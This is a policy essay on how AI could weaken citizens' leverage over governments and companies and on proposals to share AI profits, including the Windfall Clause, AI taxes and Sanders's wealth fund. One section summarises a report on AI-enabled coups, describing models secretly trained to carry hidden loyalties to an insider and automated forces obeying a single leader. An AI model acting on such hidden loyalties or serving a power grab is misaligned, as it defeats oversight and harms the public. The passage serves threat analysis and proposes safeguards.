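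Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could reduce states' dependence on their citizens in three ways. Governments need people's taxes. They need police and soldiers, who come from the public and can refuse orders. They also need people to write, interpret and enforce the law. If AI did much of the legal work, laws might become too complex for anyone to challenge without an AI system's help.

They also see a danger in having the state support people if AI puts them out of work, because these citizens would depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Even with generous payments, these citizens could be in roughly the position of Kuwaitis, whose benefits did not stop the emir from dissolving their parliament.

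The weakest assumption here is that competition would stop anyone from holding back, even after the harm became visible. Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could concentrate power, disputes it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He reasons that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people, and that governments could tax AI systems' earnings at more than 50%. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose power against their will, provided their AI did what they wanted and told them the truth. They could see the problem coming and would have few others to negotiate with. He guesses that everyone losing power in this way is about a tenth as likely as a few people ending up with nearly all of it.

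This is a strong reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it gives little reassurance to people outside those few dozen. Davidson accepts that power could pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials once the state no longer needed other people's work. Everyone else would then depend on their goodwill.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios like this one leave out resistance. He points out that every change in them reinforces the next, whereas people who feel threatened by a technology usually organise against it, sometimes before it arrives. He argues that this conflict makes the outcome much less predictable, not that the people resisting would win.

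Handing over work does not always mean handing over control. According to Gupta (2026), in *The Gradual Disempowerment of the Roman Empire*, the Roman elite left medicine, teaching and accounting largely to Greeks, many of them enslaved, but kept the law, the army and the Senate. He thinks this worked well for the Romans. The early emperors also relied on Greeks to run much of the government, perhaps because slaves and former slaves depended entirely on the emperor's favour. Romans of equestrian rank, who had careers and reputations of their own, later took over those posts. An AI system that obeys only its owner would be more like the dependent Greeks than the equestrians.

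### Seizing power with fewer helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways someone might use AI to seize power. Today, anyone attempting this needs soldiers to take buildings and officials to keep the state running afterwards, and any of them can refuse or raise the alarm. AI that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to serve his own interests, and those models might later spread through the government. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

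The argument requires AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and either a large lead for one group or a government careless enough to let one person command its automated forces. A coup would be harder if rivals had comparable AI, if military AI were required to refuse illegal orders, or if outsiders tested AI for hidden loyalties. The report recommends the last two measures. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar doubted that checks developed over centuries for human speeds and abilities would carry over to AI.

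Of the three arguments, this is the most serious for courts and elections. A country could keep paying its people well and still have no one able to force a leader who lost an election to leave office.

### Jobs, staff and suppliers

Most people have not yet lost their leverage as workers. Andy Hall, a political scientist, wrote in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* in May 2026 that employment figures showed hardly any sign of AI eliminating jobs. Unemployment among recent American graduates first rose above the rate for all workers in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The evidence of harm is stronger for young people in particular occupations. Stanford researchers reported in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Forecasts vary a great deal, and *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*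 (2026) finds that models differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable.

Hall expects a serious backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI. He cites estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. If that holds when AI causes the unemployment, people who lose their jobs will keep considerable influence. He also doubts that AI companies can design a new social contract in advance, because the powerful usually concede one under pressure. But his examples are the New Deal, which came amid sit-down strikes, and Britain's welfare state, which followed wartime mobilisation. In both cases the government or employers needed the people making demands, so the examples also support Drago and Laine's argument.

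AI companies' staff have had more leverage than most workers. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but in February 2025 it dropped that promise.

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale, threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The employees' threat defeated the only body with formal power to dismiss him, so staff pressure can weaken accountability as well as strengthen it. Staff pressure will also have less effect as AI companies' models take over more of the research.

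AI companies also depend on other powerful organisations. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Since 2022 the US government has used its influence over this supply chain to limit the chips that China can buy. A government that can block a company's chips can also tax the company or take it over, as oil states did with foreign oil companies in the 1970s. These powers put the owners under the government's control, but they give the public a say only if the public can remove that government.

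### Voters against data centres

AI also needs land and electricity, and ordinary people have obstructed companies' plans to build data centres. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months, according to Fortune (2026). Maine came within one vote in its House of becoming the first state to ban new data centres. Delayed projects may still go ahead, so the $130 billion overstates what opponents have permanently prevented.

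Data centres lost 40 of the 41 local ballot measures about them in the November elections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). All ten Ohio cities and villages that voted on charter amendments backed by a local campaign to restrict large data centres passed them, some with more than 70% of the vote. Georgia's voters gave Democrats control of the commission that regulates electricity companies for the first time since 1996. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine want to pause data centre construction (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars through its network but achieved little.

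Needing fewer workers seems to have hurt the companies here. A data centre employs few people once it is running, so a town that refuses one gives up some tax revenue but not many jobs. Few company towns could have refused their employer and lost so little. Texas gives data centres a sales tax exemption whose cost is approaching a projected $3.3 billion, and an organiser told Ruddock that rural voters resented it while their schools were closing.

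Local opposition has changed some companies' behaviour. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates that cover the cost of supplying its data centres and not to ask towns for property tax cuts. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) describes, in the context of the local backlash, a deal that President Trump had made with major technology companies by April. By August opposition had disrupted the companies' plans so much that Trump defended the industry, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026).

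These votes give people control over where AI companies build, but very little over what they do with AI. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that many voters were worried about electricity bills and land use. A ban in Granville, Ohio, does not affect how OpenAI tests its models. Companies can also build somewhere friendlier, such as Starbase, where SpaceX's own employees sit on the city commission. Once a data centre is running, though, its owner cannot easily move it, which puts a government that wants to tax it in a stronger position, but the owner can still copy the models to another site.

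### Lawsuits and new laws

Lawsuits have produced results without much help from mass movements. In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. A week later OpenAI announced parental controls. The Federal Trade Commission then ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. That November Character.AI, which families had also sued, barred under-18s from open-ended chats. The timing suggests that the pressure worked, though the companies may have been planning some of these changes anyway.

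Laws on the most advanced AI models mostly require what some companies already did. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Several already published such plans voluntarily, so the main change is that they can no longer stop whenever they like. New York passed a similar law. But in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

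Laws like these are easier to pass while people still have something to bargain with. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing the units of text that AI models process, and argues that governments should do so before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The paper wrongly claims that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on that claim. People can win a law today by threatening to strike or to refuse building permits, and the law may still be in force when they can no longer make the threat. The law will be safer in a constitution than in an ordinary statute. Alaska's dividend was set by statute, and the governor was able to halve it.

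The table sorts the checks by what is likely to happen to them if AI owners come to need far fewer people.

| Check | What it relies on | What AI is likely to change |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely to weaken** | | |
| Strikes | Employers who cannot replace their workers | Machines become the replacements |
| Leaving a job or town | Employers who want people to stay | Owners no longer compete for most workers |
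| Tax bargaining | Governments that need money from many people | A few AI companies supply the revenue |
| Riots and mass protest | Soldiers and police who may refuse orders | Automated forces do not refuse unless someone designs them to |
| Pressure from AI companies' staff | Scarce research skills | Models do more of the research |
| **Likely to persist** | | |
| Rival owners and states | Several powers of similar strength | Little, unless one gets far ahead |
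| Honour and reputation | Owners who want to be admired | Little, but it never worked on owners who did not care |
| Refusing land and electricity | Companies that need new sites, and towns with the legal power to say no | Little while the companies keep building |
| **Need new law beforehand** | | |
| Courts | Judges whom officials obey, and a right to sue | People harmed by AI need that right before owners can block it |
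| Elections and the secret ballot | Forces that will obey the winner | The law must stop any one person from commanding automated police and soldiers |
| Taxes on AI profits | A government willing to collect them | Voters need to secure the tax while governments still depend on them |

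## Rules that would turn an AI windfall into something owed

Before AI profits arrive, people could use the bargaining power they still have to make companies agree to share them, for example by contract. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), whose funders included OpenAI, worked out the most detailed plan for such a contract in *The Windfall Clause*. A company would agree now to give away a rising share of any windfall profits, which they suggest defining as profits of at least 1% of the world's economic output.

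### How the Windfall Clause works

The clause measures a company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of world output that year, because a fixed dollar threshold would soon be outdated if AI made the economy grow quickly. It divides the profit into bands, much like an income tax, and the company gives away a larger share of each higher band. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, roughly its present size, and one company's profit is 2% of that, or $2.4 trillion.

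| Band of profit, as a share of world output | Share of the band given away | Profit in the band | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |
| Total | | $2,400 billion | $250.8 billion |

The company owes 0.209% of world output, or about 10% of its profit. Shared equally among everyone alive, that is about $30 per person a year. A company whose profit equaled 20% of world output would owe about a third of that profit.

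The rates are illustrative, and companies would owe very little on profits below 1% of world output. A company that made $500 billion would owe $3.8 billion, less than 1% of its profit. The clause would also collect little from several large companies that each stayed below that level. Five companies that each made 0.9% of world output would together owe $48 billion, while a single company with the same total profit would owe $851 billion.

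The contract needs another party, so the company would sign it with a body that will distribute the money. American courts have traditionally favoured promises to charities, and some will enforce one even if the charity gave nothing in return. The small payments in the second band would also make the contract easier to enforce, because a company that has paid for years can hardly argue that it never meant to be bound.

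Shareholders might object that directors have no right to give away $250 billion. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows only reasonable corporate gifts. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when it was signed. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been valued at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them, but the grant was probably reasonable at the time. Shareholders would normally have about three years after signing to sue.

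The expected cost of promising to share a windfall can be low. In one example, a company has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. At a discount rate of 10%, the promise costs it about $650 million today, roughly 60% more than the most generous American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. If the chance were 20%, the same promise would cost $13 billion. Companies therefore have the most reason to sign while a windfall still looks unlikely.

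O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible recipients. The first is a fund whose experts pay for whatever projects do the most good. The second pays teams to use AI on problems such as health and the environment. The third is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, which gives ordinary people the strongest claim because beneficiaries can usually take trustees to court.

One reason the report gives for companies to sign is close to the claim that benefaction substitutes for accountability. Governments might be less likely to tax a signatory heavily or take it over, partly because people who expected payments would press them not to interfere. Households with a windfall income might also be less likely to support drastic political change. O'Keefe and colleagues present this as a benefit to society as well as to companies. It would benefit society if the alternative were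 violence, but it could also protect a company from a justified tax.

### Could a company escape the clause?

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2020 that a company with trillions at stake would pay almost anything for a loophole. In his example, a signatory with $11 trillion in yearly profits might rationally spend $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid a single year's payment. The clause's drafters would have perhaps $10 million to anticipate what those lawyers would try. Leike doubted that any court case had tested a mismatch much above a thousand to one. In a British libel case, McDonald's spent several million dollars against two campaigners who had about £30,000, and the campaigners lost.

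Leike's figure is too high, since a company would not pay more to escape the obligation than it owed. Under the schedule above, a company with $11 trillion in profits would owe about $2 trillion, which is still 200,000 times the drafting budget. Extra spending on lawyers also helps less and less, because a judge can read only so many briefs. But a company that rich could try to get the law changed or the judge replaced.

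O'Keefe and colleagues answer the more ordinary ways of evading the contract fairly well. The contract can count subsidiaries' profits, and a company that sold its AI to a buyer outside the clause would have to count the price as profit. The company could also agree in advance to pay the recipients' legal fees and give them access to any AI that would help the company in court. They concede that no contract can guarantee that courts will still be able to enforce it against one of the most powerful organisations in the world.

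A company that can renegotiate its promise with a friendly recipient may not need to break it. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that to go to its nonprofit. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this as a precedent for the clause. OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, and the nonprofit got its 26% stake and warrant instead. The exchange may have been fair, but the directors who agreed to it for the nonprofit also oversaw the company.

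### Who chooses where the money goes?

The blog post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mostly benefit chief executives. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company that makes $2.4 trillion in profit has a $240 billion share. Under the clause, the company gives away $251 billion and his share falls to about $215 billion. But if he also chooses who gets the donations, he controls nearly twice as much money as before. He could not spend the donated money on yachts, but he could fund political causes with it. Without the clause, that money would have gone to a much wider group, including people with pension savings.

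This could also make companies race harder to build powerful AI. A chief executive who loses the race might accept a rival's shareholders getting rich, but not a rival spending trillions on causes he hates.

The 2020 proposal does not give chief executives this power. In each of its sketches the money goes to a separate body, though it suggests letting companies have some influence to win their support. The post's author explained in the comments that the criticism was aimed at how companies would probably carry out the idea, and that the author knew of no company that had set up a binding trust for it. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns, suggests that the worry was realistic. The post's remedy is for companies to agree beforehand on who gets the money, for example by committing to pay everyone in the world the same amount in cash.

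Investors may also prefer companies that have not signed, which would leave the more public-spirited companies short of money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories promise shares instead of cash, and give new investors a prior claim on profits. They admit that if the clause unavoidably creates bad incentives, it may not be worth pursuing. The recipients' shares would also carry no votes, so the public would get part of the profits but no say over the AI.

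### A model in which companies want to sign

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, tested whether companies would join such a clause, using an earlier model of a race to build powerful AI. Each company chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The fastest company wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1, and a loser gets some value from the rival's win, say 0.5.

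Suppose the leader has a capability advantage of 0.2. If it chooses a safety level of 0.4, the other company can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to 0.2. Winning that way is worth 0.2 to the other company, and losing is also worth 0.2, half of 0.4, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. If the leader were any safer, the other company would undercut it. The leader therefore stops at 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

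Now suppose both companies agree that the winner will give 71% of the prize to causes they value at 0.6, compared with 1 for money they keep. Losing hurts less, because the loser also values the causes. The leader can now be completely safe without tempting the other company to undercut it. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.71, even though it gives away most of the prize.

Companies can also gain if they sign before they know who is ahead. In the paper's standard case, with two companies, the chance of disaster is about 23% without a clause. Both would do better by pledging the entire prize if they value donating it at least about 60% as much as keeping it. More competitors make the race more dangerous, so companies would accept a clause even if they valued the donations less.

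The result depends on several strong assumptions. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one refusal stops it. The result also assumes that a disaster would hurt all the companies equally and that no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. Companies must also care a great deal about the causes, which is doubtful when their investors want the profits. A leader far enough ahead to be safe has nothing to gain from signing.

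Bova and colleagues also find that companies would rarely want to leave the clause once they learned who was ahead. That is reassuring about the race, but the winner benefits from the clause only while its rivals are still deciding how safe to be. When payment comes due, the winner has already beaten its rivals and avoided disaster, so paying only costs it money. The model therefore explains why companies might sign the clause better than it explains why the winner would pay.

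### Taxes on AI

A government can tax a company without its consent or its competitors' agreement. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys the main proposals, including taxes on robots, computing power, energy and wealth. It concludes that governments are most likely to reduce inequality lastingly by spreading the income from capital, including computers and robots, more widely. They could do this by giving everyone assets, or by taxing capital to pay everyone a basic income.

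Politicians and companies have both proposed AI taxes. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested shifting taxes away from wages and towards company profits, capital gains and automated labour. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for new taxes on wealth and data centres, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. A tax on profits falls on the companies that earn them, but a tax on automated labour also falls on a hospital that uses AI to answer its phones.

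*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that lawmakers generally need to earmark tax revenue if they want it to reach the people AI has harmed, such as authors or households with higher electricity bills. California did this in 2016, when it raised tobacco taxes and put some of the money into prevention programmes in schools. Earmarking protects the recipients, but it also stops later voters from moving the money to something they need more, which is why Alaska's founders distrusted it.

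Lawmakers also have to decide whether to spend the revenue or save it. In the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), paying it straight to households reduces inequality most but leaves the public with no savings. Putting it into a public fund builds a lasting stake but helps less in the near term. Saving can also protect the money. In Alaska, for example, politicians can cut the dividend but can't spend the fund's principal.

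### Public wealth funds and government shares

OpenAI's April paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), also proposed a national public wealth fund to give every American a stake in the growth that AI brings. AI companies would provide some of the starting money, and the fund would invest in them and in other businesses. The paper describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The company received more than 400 responses and offered research grants of up to $100,000. OpenAI says one of the resulting projects will compare public wealth funds with employee ownership and other models. Critics quoted by Goldman (2026) called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI has not committed to contributing, so the fund is less definite than the stake held by OpenAI's own foundation.

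Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, introduced a far more demanding plan in June 2026. As described in his *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of half their stock. A seven-member commission would use the shares' votes to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year if it distributed 5%. At the 3% that Norway uses, the payment would be about $620.

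The tax would apply to any company whose yearly AI sales reach $200 million, Newsday reports. A company would owe nothing at $199 million and half its stock at $200 million, so companies would have a strong reason to stay below the limit by halting growth or splitting up. The Windfall Clause avoids this because its payments rise gradually. The bill could also face a constitutional challenge. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that American courts might treat a government acquisition of AI shares as a seizure that requires compensation. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad.

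The Sanders bill is unusual because it would transfer control as well as money. But seven commissioners would hold the votes, not the public directly. If a president's party also controlled the Senate, one party might end up with half the votes in every large AI company. Anyone worried that a leader could use AI to stay in power should want strong limits on that commission.

The Trump administration has considered smaller stakes. Senior officials were exploring a plan to take stakes in AI companies and distribute the proceeds to the public, according to *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (Chen, 2026). In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $50 billion, enough for a one-time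 payment of about $150 to each American. By October, an AI wealth fund was still one of several ideas that politicians and think tanks were pitching, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026).

A government that owns part of a company may become reluctant to regulate it. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* raises this objection to public ownership of AI companies, and Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want a public fund as insurance against regulation. Norway's suspension of its oil fund's ethical rules shows that the risk is real. A tax on profits also gives a government some reason to regulate lightly, but a government can tax every company without caring which ones do well.

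### Cheques, computing power and a global trust

Some AI owners would rather give people something other than shares. Elon Musk wants the federal government to send everyone a "universal high income". Sam Altman of OpenAI now prefers universal basic compute, which would give each person a portion of AI computing power, Axios reports. People could presumably use it themselves, or sell it if the rules allowed. If they couldn't sell it, it would be worth little to someone who needed rent money, and it would bring customers to whichever company supplied it. Neither proposal yet includes terms that a recipient could enforce.

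All of these American plans leave out most of the people AI will affect. The Future of Life Institute researched a Windfall Trust that would pay people around the world, starting with the most vulnerable, to create a minimum income for everyone, and in late 2024 it was turning the project into a separate organisation. Yelizarova, one of the organisation's founding researchers, makes the case for a global dividend in *The Missing Institution*. The organisation is now a "policy accelerator", according to CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, and it advises on policy instead of paying dividends. It shares its name with one of the recipients sketched in 2020, but no company has agreed to fund it with a windfall.

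The four questions show how much of each plan is still missing.

| Proposal | Who sets the amount? | Who chooses the use? | Who can withdraw it? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | The contract's schedule | The distributing body, within its rules | Neither side alone | The distributing body, and perhaps its beneficiaries |
| Tax on AI profits or automated labour | The legislature | The legislature | The legislature, by a new vote | The tax authorities |
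| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Not settled | Citizens, for any money it pays them | Not settled | Nobody until a law creates it |
| Sanders's fund | The bill, at half of each company's stock | Citizens for the dividend, the commission for the votes | Congress, by a new law | The government, against the companies |
| A stake negotiated by the government | The company and the government | The government | The government, once it owns the shares | The government |
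| Musk's federal cheques | Congress | Each recipient | Congress, by a new law | Eligible people, for the sum the law grants |
| Universal basic compute | Not settled | Each recipient, within what the AI allows | Probably the supplier | Nobody until someone signs a contract or passes a law |
| A global Windfall Trust | Not settled | Each recipient | Not settled | Beneficiaries, if someone sets up and funds the trust |

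The clause is harder to withdraw than a tax, but voters can raise a tax if it brings in too little. A country could use both, so that the clause pays people abroad who can't vote there and voters still control the tax.

### Safeguards

An AI dividend needs a fixed formula that no single official or company can override, as Alaska's governor overrode his state's dividend formula in 2016. The formula should also use a figure that the company can't easily shrink, such as its market value. A company can lower its profits by building more data centres, but it would anger its shareholders if it deliberately lowered its market value. However, a formula based on market value could require a payment in a year when the company lost money.

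The company should hand over assets early, before it knows how valuable they will become. Salutaris held on to the money he had promised Ephesus, and Anthropic still owns the fund that holds its 5%. If an independent trust already owned the shares, the company would have to take them back to break its promise, rather than simply refuse to pay, which would greatly weaken Leike's objection. The trust should then gradually sell some of the shares so that it does not depend on one company the way FTX's grant recipients did.

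Beneficiaries need their own right to sue, which those of most American charities and of Norway's oil fund lack. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving some or all people the right to challenge how a windfall fund spends its money. The fund should pay the reasonable costs of a serious case, or few people could afford to bring one. A global trust would also have to let people sue in a country with reliable courts, because many of its beneficiaries would live in countries without them.

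The company should not choose the trustees, and neither should people who hope for its money, like the university presidents on Rockefeller's proposed veto panel. Trustees who choose their own successors, like Anthropic's, can be independent of the company, but they aren't accountable to anyone else either. Beneficiaries could elect some trustees, and courts or legislatures in several countries could appoint the others, so that no single government controlled the money.

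Dio's opponents in Prusa needed an emperor's order to see his building accounts. An AI fund should publish its accounts routinely, as Norway's oil fund does. It should also list every grant, including those it makes through other charities, so that regulators can tell which groups it pays. O'Keefe and colleagues propose rewarding whistleblowers and giving written reasons for large grants, both of which would help outsiders judge the accounts.

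Unlike Peabody's grants, payments must not depend on recipients' politics. Published eligibility criteria, such as age and residence, and a right of appeal would make it harder to punish an individual critic. The 2020 proposal's expert fund falls short because it could require recipients to publicise their connection to the company, which would make it awkward for a charity to criticise its benefactor.

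Finally, voting and organising need separate protection, because even a well-designed payment does not protect them. Kuwaitis lost their parliament while their benefits continued. Chile's secret ballot and America's Wagner Act, by contrast, protected workers directly. The contract or law that creates an AI payment should state that accepting it does not waive anyone's right to sue, strike or protest, and that the company must keep paying even if voters later raise its taxes or restrict its AI. Election officials, courts and unions should also have funding from other sources, so that they can still act against the companies making the payments.
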